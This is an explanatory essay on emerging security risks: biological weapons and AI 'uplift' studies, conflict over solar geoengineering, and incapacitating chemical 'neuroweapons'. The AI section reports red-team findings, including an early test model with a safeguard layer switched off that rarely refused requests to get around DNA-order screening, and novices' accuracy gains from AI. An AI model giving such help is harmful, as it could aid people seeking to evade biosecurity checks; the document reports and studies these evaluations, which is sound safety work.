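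Defensive research can raise the same suspicion. To test a detector or a vaccine, scientists need samples of the pathogen and sometimes a model of the weapon. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the work defensive, but they are unlikely to have accepted that explanation from Moscow. Since 2022 Russia has accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, where American money had supported public health laboratories. When Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate, only China voted with it. There was little evidence for the charge, but it was easy to make because public health laboratories and weapons laboratories can use much of the same equipment.

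A false suspicion about biological weapons has already helped to justify a war. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and held up a small vial to show how little anthrax could do serious damage. Iraq had run a biological weapons programme in the 1980s, but investigators found no active programme after the invasion. No one can say how much the biological charge mattered compared with the American government's other charges against Iraq.

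Uncertainty about who is responsible also makes deterrence harder. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly calls for deterrence. Yet scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When Australia called for an international inquiry in April 2020, China soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, officially for unrelated reasons. The dispute over the pandemic's origin did not escalate beyond trade measures and angry statements, even though millions had died. This is mildly reassuring, but few governments thought anyone had released the virus on purpose.

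### A sect and a letter-writer

Small groups have so far done much less harm with biology than Joy and Rees feared. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. It tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with either. The anthrax that its members sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. In March 1995 the sect killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo underground.

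The anthrax letters of 2001 required far fewer resources. Somebody posted spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. After nearly seven years the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

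In these two cases expertise mattered more than money. Aum had the money but not enough of the right expertise, which the FBI's suspect had gained during a career of publicly funded work to protect people from anthrax. Neither attack could have started an epidemic, because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people.

### What experts expect from AI

The newest worry is that AI could supply the expertise Aum lacked. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a tool gives a person attempting a task. Most studies of uplift concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

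*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert estimated a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. If these yearly rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher.

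Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the higher figure already applied.

The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required DNA companies to check customers and orders. Nobody can test such figures, because a year without a human-caused epidemic is likely under either a 0.3 per cent or a 1.5 per cent forecast.

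### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates and nearly all with very little experience of biology, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus used was harmless. Participants had equipment and materials but no instructions, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year,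 according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

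Their other results slightly favour AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 per cent of AI users succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. From all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore quite likely gives a small benefit, but probably not a very large one, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

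In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each study group would complete the core tasks. Almost all of them expected more than the study found.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
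| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate. Perhaps they had forgotten what it is like to be a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer before the trial results came out was 0.3 per cent, the same as in the earlier survey, although AI had by then passed the virology test that experts had said would raise the risk fivefold. The comparison is loose because the participants and the exact question were different, but it suggests that experts' forecasts of how an event would change their estimates are a poor guide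 to what they will believe after it happens.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. They said it would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to roughly double the risk, which makes sense if an attacker would still face other obstacles. Forecasters disagreed with one another by much more than any of these changes. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold difference.

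### Novices at a computer

A second study, with AI models of about the same age, found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. Nearly 90 per cent of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

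The studies differ mainly in what counted as success. Participants working at a computer needed only a correct answer, while those in the laboratory also had to recognise that the answer was correct, pick the right materials from a long list and carry out the work for days without spoiling it. Each added stage lowers the chance of finishing. Someone with a 40 per cent chance of completing each of three independent stages, for example, will complete all three only about 6 per cent of the time. If help raised the chance at each stage to 50 per cent, the share who finished would roughly double, to 12.5 per cent. The weak result in the laboratory trial could therefore change fast as models improve.

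AI users did better on all but one of the eight computer tests. For that one, the researchers had given everybody the scientific paper they needed, which fits the idea that AI mostly helped people find the right knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were sometimes rejecting or spoiling good advice. They call the step from computer tasks to real laboratories an urgent open question.

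In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, offered another explanation for the laboratory result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. On the original count, 56 AI users had chosen the right materials for one difficult task but only 12 had completed it, which suggested that poor manual skill was the problem. The notebooks showed that many had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and a workable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, which is respectable for beginners.

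Some of those who planned badly would no doubt have failed in the lab anyway. Still, the finding matters for the future because developers can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

### The models of 2026

Many older biology tests can no longer distinguish between strong AI models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent progress has been concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real dangers.

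In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an exercise in which six two-person teams used its Mythos 5 model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team with one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders thought would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The same model was less help to people playing the attackers in an exercise. All five teams of non-experts said it had helped them, but every plan they produced still had critical gaps. The samples were very small, and the crop exercise had no comparison teams working without AI.

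Anthropic distinguishes between helping someone make a known weapon and replacing the rare experts who could develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but fell short of the second, higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the next version, released in November, is also below that threshold. He quotes the company's finding that no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but complains that it is unclear what score would cross it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this judgement. It offers the version with looser biology safeguards only to organisations it has vetted, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

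Independent testing of a competitor's model had similar results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as highly capable in biology, but without a distinct jump over earlier ones. Versions with full safeguards always refused requests for help getting around the checks on DNA orders, but an early test version with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI changed the model, and the new version refused every time.

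There is little evidence of actual misuse. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for worrying biological research. Researchers have mostly studied novices, but a trained biologist who needs help with one stage of a project may gain more from AI than a novice who needs help with every stage.

### Designed viruses and mirror life

AI can also help design new living things. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that an AI model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses cannot infect people and might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. General-purpose AI systems can operate the specialised design tools, but SecureBio's *2025 in Review* found that they do so inconsistently.

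Software that screens DNA orders can miss new designs because it works largely by comparing each order with known threats. Microsoft researchers reported such a weakness in 2025, after helping the companies fix most of it. Designing a disease that would spread among people is much harder than designing a virus that infects bacteria in a dish, because the designer cannot easily test whether the disease works.

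Mirror life, the subject of the 2024 warning by 38 scientists, would differ even more from existing life. Many of the molecules in living things can take left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on earth uses only one form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and predators recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that a mirror bacterium would escape both. Nobody can make such a cell yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. A mirror bacterium might be less dangerous than feared because it could not digest much of the food around it, though the scientists argued that it could live on simple nutrients that have no left or right form.

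Mirror life is an unusual potential cause of conflict because a government that used it as a weapon could not expect to survive its own attack. States therefore have little reason to compete to develop it. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had earlier hoped to create mirror cells themselves. An agreement not to create them should be easier to reach than most arms control agreements, because the countries that signed it would give up very little.

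### Are the dangers exaggerated?

Many specialists doubt that better information makes biological weapons much easier to build. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Soviet and Iraqi scientists struggled to repeat work even when they had instructions, and secrecy made this harder by separating people who could have helped one another. Aum Shinrikyo's failure to make an effective biological weapon fits this argument well.

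Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks and learn to follow a procedure reliably within months, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Jia et al. believe the simplest way to cause harm needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

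In the laboratory trial, more than half the novices learned to keep human cells alive even without AI, which gives some support to the view that the necessary skills are common. Biological attacks are nevertheless rare, most likely because very few people want to carry one out. AI does not obviously increase the number of such people, though it might increase the harm each of them could do.

Another objection is that diseases make poor weapons of war. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. During the Second World War, the Japanese army's Unit 731 spread plague and other diseases in China, killing thousands of civilians at least. Many Japanese soldiers reportedly fell ill when they moved into contaminated areas. Before Nixon ended the American programme, the biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the United States, which already had nuclear weapons,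 would not benefit from showing poorer countries how to make a cheap alternative.

This is a good argument against using a contagious disease on a battlefield. It applies less well to anthrax, which does not spread between people, or to the secret destruction of another country's crops and livestock. It also would not discourage a doomsday sect. Even governments have ignored it. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still, according to Alibek, prepared smallpox and plague for use against distant cities.

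## Could one country's geoengineering lead to conflict?

Solar geoengineering would be hard to hide, unlike biological weapons, which worry governments partly because nobody can be sure who has them. A government that tried geoengineering would probably be trying to protect its own people from heat, but it would also change the temperature for everyone else, including countries that wanted less cooling or none.

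### How it would work

Scientists got the idea for stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied form of solar geoengineering, from volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas formed tiny droplets that reflected sunlight and cooled the earth's surface by about 0.5 °C for a year or two, until they fell out. The method would imitate this with aircraft. Blocking about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight would cool the planet noticeably, but the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as people wanted the cooling, perhaps for a century or more. Carbon dioxide would still stay in the air and go on making the oceans more acidic.

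Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider what it would take to make the planet 1 °C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. They think this would be recklessly fast, but some influential commentators have proposed something like it. Cooling the planet this quickly would require between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of from just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft, of a type nobody has built. It would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which a large economy could afford alone. Cutting the world's greenhouse gas emissions would cost far more.

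Climate models consistently predict that temperatures would start to fall within months, but their predictions of rainfall are much less reliable. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that for some regions, some models predict more rain and others less.

### The free driver

Each country is tempted to leave the cost of cutting emissions to others, a "free rider" problem that also affects the protection against catastrophes in the 2014 Oxford brief. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Weitzman (2015) pointed out that solar geoengineering has the opposite problem. It is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling, which he called the "free driver", can provide it itself, and all the others get the same amount whether they want it or not.

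Suppose three countries want 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 °C of cooling, and each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets.

| | No cooling | 0.87 °C (the average) | 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to the country that wants 0.3 °C | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| Loss to the country that wants 0.8 °C | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Loss to the country that wants 1.5 °C | 2.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
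| Total loss (rounded) | 2.98 | 0.73 | 1.93 |

If the country that wants the most cooling acts alone, it cools the planet by 1.5 °C, and the three countries' total loss is 1.93. Three-quarters of that loss falls on the country that wants the least cooling. Cooling by the average of the amounts the three countries want would reduce the total loss to about 0.73, the lowest possible. With no cooling, the total loss would be higher than if one country acted alone, and even the middle country would be slightly worse off. With these numbers, only the country that wants the least cooling would prefer a complete ban to one country acting alone.

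In Weitzman's own model, a country's losses are proportional to the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, rather than to the square of that gap, and each degree of too much cooling does more harm than each degree of too little. He proposed that countries vote on the amount of cooling, with votes in proportion to population. An increase would need three-quarters of the votes, while a quarter would be enough for a reduction. He derived the three-quarters rule by assuming that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. He admitted that this figure was somewhat arbitrary and that the scheme was almost certainly naive.

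Under this voting rule, the most reluctant country in the example could set the temperature instead of the keenest. If the three countries have equal populations, two of them have only 67 per cent of the votes, which is too few to pass any proposal above 0.3 °C. The keenest country would then have a strong reason to ignore the result.

### A game with 144 students

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's prediction on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in pairs, for money, with no mention of the climate. In the main part of the experiment, each group of six pairs shared one number, which every pair could pay to raise in each round. Two pairs had a target of 2, two had a target of 6 and two had a target of 10, and a pair earned less the further the number was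 from its target.

The keenest pairs behaved as free drivers and paid for most of the increase. The number averaged 9.8, although 6 would have been best for the group. The groups earned 82 per cent of what they could have earned together.

Other groups could also pay to push the number down. A country might do the equivalent by releasing gases or soot that warm the planet. In these groups the number averaged 5.97, almost exactly the ideal of 6, but it varied widely from round to round. It was exactly 6 in fewer than 5 per cent of rounds, zero or lower in 23 per cent, and 15 or higher in 16 per cent. Earnings fell to 34 per cent of the maximum. The pairs that wanted 10 did worst, earning an average of 23 per round instead of 115, but the others also lost heavily.

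In theory, the pairs at the two extremes should have pushed as hard as they could in opposite directions, which would have wasted money but kept the number steady at 6. In practice they held back, perhaps to avoid escalation, and this made them hard to predict. The resulting swings in the number cost about twice as much as the wasted effort.

The experiment has limits. Only six groups played under each set of rules, and pairs could not talk to one another, as governments would, or threaten sanctions or war. Still, the students kept pushing even though they knew their rivals could undo their cooling, which is a reason to doubt an argument that the analysts Lee Lane and Eric Bickel made in 2013. Lane and Bickel thought a country that knew this about its rivals would have less reason to act alone and more reason to cooperate.

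### Failed monsoons and sudden warming

If one country started to cool the planet and the monsoon failed in a neighbouring country the following year, scientists might need many years of data to tell whether the cooling was to blame, because monsoons sometimes fail anyway. In *The International Politics of Climate Engineering*, a review of about fifty works, Horton and Reynolds (2016) point out that this uncertainty might not matter politically. A government could accuse its neighbour without believing the charge, because it wanted compensation or somebody to blame for a bad harvest.

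Sometimes the accusation would be justified. If a country released particles over only one hemisphere, the tropical rain belt would move away from the cooler side, according to *Unilateral Deployment*, published by the solar geoengineering website SRM360. Cooling only the north could therefore cause severe drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A careful government would release particles over both hemispheres, but it would need airfields in both.

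Better measurement would settle some disputes, though probably not those about who is to blame for a drought. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Kushnir (2026) argues that engineered particles could help scientists build the instruments that any decision would require.

Stopping a geoengineering programme could be as contentious as starting one. If a war, a coup or a financial crisis grounded the aircraft, the particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, and the warming they had offset would return. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* calls this termination shock and describes a buffer period of several months after the flights stop. If a programme had been offsetting 1 °C of warming and most of it came back within ten years, the planet would warm about four times as fast as it does today, leaving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt. A programme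 that offset only 0.2 °C could stop without much harm, so the danger depends on how much warming countries choose to offset.

The economist Scott Barrett thinks a long interruption of geoengineering is unlikely, because continuing would be cheap and every government would see the harm in stopping. That is plausible if a strike or a bankruptcy caused the interruption, since another country could take over. It is less plausible after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, when the rebound in temperature would add to the disaster.

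Termination shock would also make a long-running programme safer from attack. A country that opposed the programme might bomb its airfields in the first year, but after thirty years it would suffer from the resulting rebound in warming along with everyone else. The country running the programme could then threaten to stop it. This resembles the exchange of hostages that Schelling saw in nuclear deterrence, except that carrying out the threat would directly harm the country that made it.

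### Could a lone country keep going?

In a 2021 estimate on climate change, American intelligence agencies warned of an "increasing chance that countries will unilaterally test and deploy large-scale solar geoengineering" (quoted in The Wire China, 2022). Some writers have also worried that private individuals might do the same. In 2008 the political scientist David Victor imagined a billionaire called Greenfinger who appoints himself protector of the planet.

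Greenfinger would have trouble finding aircraft. Horton and colleagues count only ten countries whose aerospace industries could produce the fleet: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Those industries depend too heavily on their governments to defy them. More countries might manage a smaller deployment. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* suggests that modified versions of existing aircraft could release particles over the poles, where the stratosphere is lower.

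Politics would further limit which countries could act alone. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition. If India tried it and both objected, China could cut off the ingredients on which India's large pharmaceutical industry depends, and either could attack its computer networks. SRM360 adds that the country responsible would suffer such penalties at once, while the benefits would take years to appear and would be shared by the whole world. Weitzman's free driver faces no such penalties. A sensible leader who wanted cooling would therefore look for partners first, and Horton and Reynolds report a similar argument that incentives favour a "logic of multilateralism".

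The political scientist Joshua Horton wrote or co-wrote all three of these works, so they are not independent. Horton and colleagues draw some support from the Cold War. Scientific research in Antarctica went ahead when both superpowers wanted it. The two also signed a treaty in 1963 after turning against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and such tests eventually ended.

Stopping a country can take years, even when it is much weaker than those opposing it. France and China had far less power than the United States or the Soviet Union, yet they kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, years after the superpowers had agreed to stop. A cooling programme would be easier to obstruct than occasional tests because its aircraft would have to fly almost every day for decades, but ten years of defiance would be long enough to affect many harvests.

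Another of their cases more closely resembles a dispute over geoengineering. In the early 1960s the US Air Force planned to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy them by launching needles in the opposite direction. The Americans went ahead in 1963, and the Soviet Union only complained to the United Nations. A superpower can evidently act alone, and its rivals may not carry out the countermeasures they threaten.

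A cooling programme would matter far more to other countries than needles in space. The United States and China are the two countries least able to stop each other, and Horton and colleagues admit that nobody can predict how a dispute between them would end. They think a war over cooling alone is unlikely. They are more concerned that it would inflame existing quarrels, for example if one side built remote airfields for the programme and the other saw them as military bases, which would be an ordinary security dilemma.

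### Weather as a weapon

The United States has already tried to use the weather in a war. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Laos and neighbouring areas to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. They flew about 2,600 missions, but nobody established how much extra rain fell. Journalists exposed the operation in the early 1970s, and the outcry helped bring about a treaty.

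The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention forbids countries to use the environment as a weapon against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. It expressly allows peaceful uses, so it probably would not cover a government that accidentally ruined another country's harvest while trying to cool its own climate. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, say that the original Soviet proposal of 1974 would in effect have banned solar geoengineering, and that the United States insisted on weaker wording. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

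Horton and Reynolds doubt that solar geoengineering would make a useful weapon. Nobody could aim it at one country, its effects would be slow and hard to predict, and it might harm the attacker and its allies. Möller and Young reply that a weapon need not be precise. Governments threaten one another with nuclear weapons even though using them could be suicidal, and a country could likewise threaten to start or withhold cooling.

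A geoengineering threat would be less credible than a nuclear one. A nuclear threat works because a government could carry it out in minutes, before anyone could stop it. Few would believe a government that threatened to spend years and tens of billions of dollars damaging everyone's weather, including its own. But Möller and Young also cite interviews in which national security professionals readily imagined the technology as a weapon, unlike most climate scientists. If such people advise governments, those governments may be alarmed by a rival's programme even if it has no military value. European governments made a comparable mistake in 1914, when they overestimated the advantage of attacking.

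### A remedy that depends on the disease

Unlike the other technologies in this debate, solar geoengineering would interest hardly anyone if the planet were not warming. As the heat gets worse, governments will be more tempted to use it, and their preferred temperatures may be further apart. The chance of conflict over geoengineering therefore depends partly on how well the world deals with emissions.

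Geoengineering might also prevent conflicts. Horton and Reynolds cite modelling in which it removed about 80 per cent of the regional changes in temperature and rainfall expected from climate change. If that is roughly right, countries would have fewer droughts to quarrel over. A fair assessment would count both the tensions the technology caused and those it relieved, but nobody has reliable figures for either.

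Cheap cooling could also make governments less willing to cut emissions, though scholars disagree about how likely this is. If it did, more carbon dioxide would build up in the atmosphere, so the cooling would have to be stronger and last longer, and stopping it suddenly would do more damage.

Poorer countries have particular reason to be ambivalent about geoengineering, because many suffer most from heat and might welcome relief but have little say over what the major powers do. In 2011, Bolivia objected that industrial countries would be experimenting on a planet they share with people who had done least to cause climate change.

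### Where things stand in late 2026

No government is known to have decided to cool the planet. Two start-ups have drawn most of the attention. Make Sunsets, an American company, sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons, in amounts far too small to affect the global temperature. It has 13 months of cash left (Kloosterman, 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*). Stardust, a more serious Israeli-American venture, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). A company like Stardust could make it easier for a country to start a cooling programme, though the country would still need aircraft.

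Public research remains small and controversial. Harvard scientists gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. It also supports research on the politics of geoengineering and pays for part of Young's work with Möller.

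Geoengineering is becoming more respectable. In October 2026, more than 250 researchers, campaigners and funders from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day conference on the subject. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes them as still deeply divided over money, governance and whether anyone should use the technology. It also notes that the United Nations now accepts the world will miss the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

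Bans are also spreading. Mexico announced one in 2023, after Make Sunsets launched balloons there without permission. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of the American laws wrongly believed that aircraft were already spraying chemicals to control the weather, but *Bipartisan Backlash Against Geoengineering and Carbon Removal in the United States* (McBride, 2025) finds broader opposition, in both parties. These laws can stop a start-up with balloons, but a state law would probably not bind the federal government, the American authority most able to run a large programme.

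International rules are weaker still. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention asked governments to hold off on large-scale geoengineering, but the request is not binding and the United States has never joined the convention. Hundreds of researchers have since signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would also end public funding for developing the technology. Horton and colleagues would start instead with talks between the United States and China, while making sure that poorer countries have a real voice. Governments have considered two resolutions on geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. Switzerland withdrew the second in 2024 after governments could not agree whether to study solar geoengineering further or rule it out.

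## Could neuroscience produce destabilising weapons?

Security specialists worry about several uses of neuroscience, which they often group under the word "neuroweapon". The word can mean a chemical that makes people unconscious or confused, a device that reads or stimulates the brain, or propaganda that exploits what scientists know about how people think. Of these, only chemicals have demonstrably killed anyone. Brain devices are still mostly medical and experimental, and nobody has shown that brain science makes propaganda much more persuasive. A weapon aimed at the brain would not spread like a virus or change the rainfall of a whole region.

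### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, armed Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre with 800 to 900 people inside and threatened to kill them unless Russian troops left Chechnya. Three days later, Russian special forces filled the building with a secret chemical, probably related to fentanyl, a painkiller that hospitals have used since the 1960s. Once it had taken effect, they went in and shot all the hostage-takers. According to *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* (Crowley and Dando, 2024), the chemical also killed more than 120 hostages and left many others with lasting health problems. Crowley and Dando, who study arms control at the University of Bradford, know of no other well-documented use of such a chemical in a large anti-terrorist operation.

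The Royal Society's *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012), a study of neuroscience and conflict, puts the number of dead hostages at 129. Depending on the figures used, the rescuers killed between 13 and 16 per cent of the hostages. During the Cold War, Western chemical weapons laboratories had considered a death rate above 2 per cent unacceptable for this kind of weapon. But the separatists had explosives, and an ordinary assault might have killed more people.

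Anaesthetics are much safer in a hospital than as weapons. Every drug has a gap between the dose that works and the dose that does serious harm. An anaesthetist can manage even a narrow gap by adjusting the dose for one patient and keeping that patient breathing. Soldiers who release a drug into a building can do neither. Some people inhale far more than others, and children and the sick are more vulnerable. To be sure of stopping a man with a detonator, the soldiers need a dose that will overcome the most resistant person in the room, which may be an overdose for the weakest. In Moscow, many hostages suffocated because of the position they had collapsed in, and doctors could not treat the survivors properly because the special forces refused to tell them what the chemical was.

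The Royal Society concluded that nobody could make an "absolutely safe" weapon of this kind, although drugs were acting on the brain with increasing precision. That judgement is fourteen years old, but it is based on differences between people and the confusion of a real attack, and better drugs would remove neither. A government willing to kill its targets would not need new neuroscience, because nerve agents such as sarin, which also act on the nervous system, have existed since the 1930s.

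### An exemption for the police

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons, including those that only disable people temporarily. It has been one of the more successful disarmament treaties. It had 193 members in December 2025, and all declared stockpiles had been destroyed by 2023, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. But the convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", so that police can use tear gas. The negotiators left it unclear whether this exemption also covers anaesthetics.

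Governments have read the convention in different ways. In 1992 a British minister told Parliament that police could use only riot control agents, whose effects soon wear off. By 2009 the British government said other incapacitating chemicals were acceptable if the types and quantities suited police work. Few governments criticised Russia after the Moscow siege, and the convention's members did not directly address the question at their review conference six months later. The Royal Society warned that others might take this silence for consent. It also feared that police programmes could hide military ones. According to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the US State Department later voiced the same suspicion about unnamed countries.

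In December 2021, members of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, adopted a decision meant to close the gap. Australia, Switzerland and the United States had led the campaign for it. Under the decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), spraying such chemicals does not count as law enforcement. The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, so fewer than half of the 193 members voted for it. China, Iran and Russia voted against, and joined Syria in declaring that it went beyond the members' powers and had no legal effect. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, also complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, he said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming and medicine.

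Crowley and Dando welcome the decision, but they agree with Shulgin that it lacks a definition, and they want the OPCW to draw up a list of examples. They also point out that it covers only aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, so a government could still claim the right to disable people in some other way. A government that believed it had found a safer drug could also try to reopen the question, because the members based the decision on "the current state of scientific and technological progress" and asked their scientific advisers to keep the subject under review.

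The two researchers worry most about what governments will believe about one another. If several countries develop such weapons, or their neighbours wrongly think they have, others may start their own programmes and then investigate a wider range of chemicals. This security dilemma could gradually weaken the ban even if no government openly rejects it.

### Accusations against Iran

Relations with Iran show how such suspicions can escalate. In 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW said the United States was concerned that Iran was pursuing chemicals of this kind "for offensive purposes", as The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018) reported. On 1 July 2025, a week after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran ended, an Israeli diplomat said that Iran had spent two decades turning pharmaceutical drugs, mainly anaesthetics, into weapons. In a memo, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies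 (FDD, 2026), which campaigns in Washington for a hard line on Iran, argued that America and Israel might eventually have to bomb the programme.

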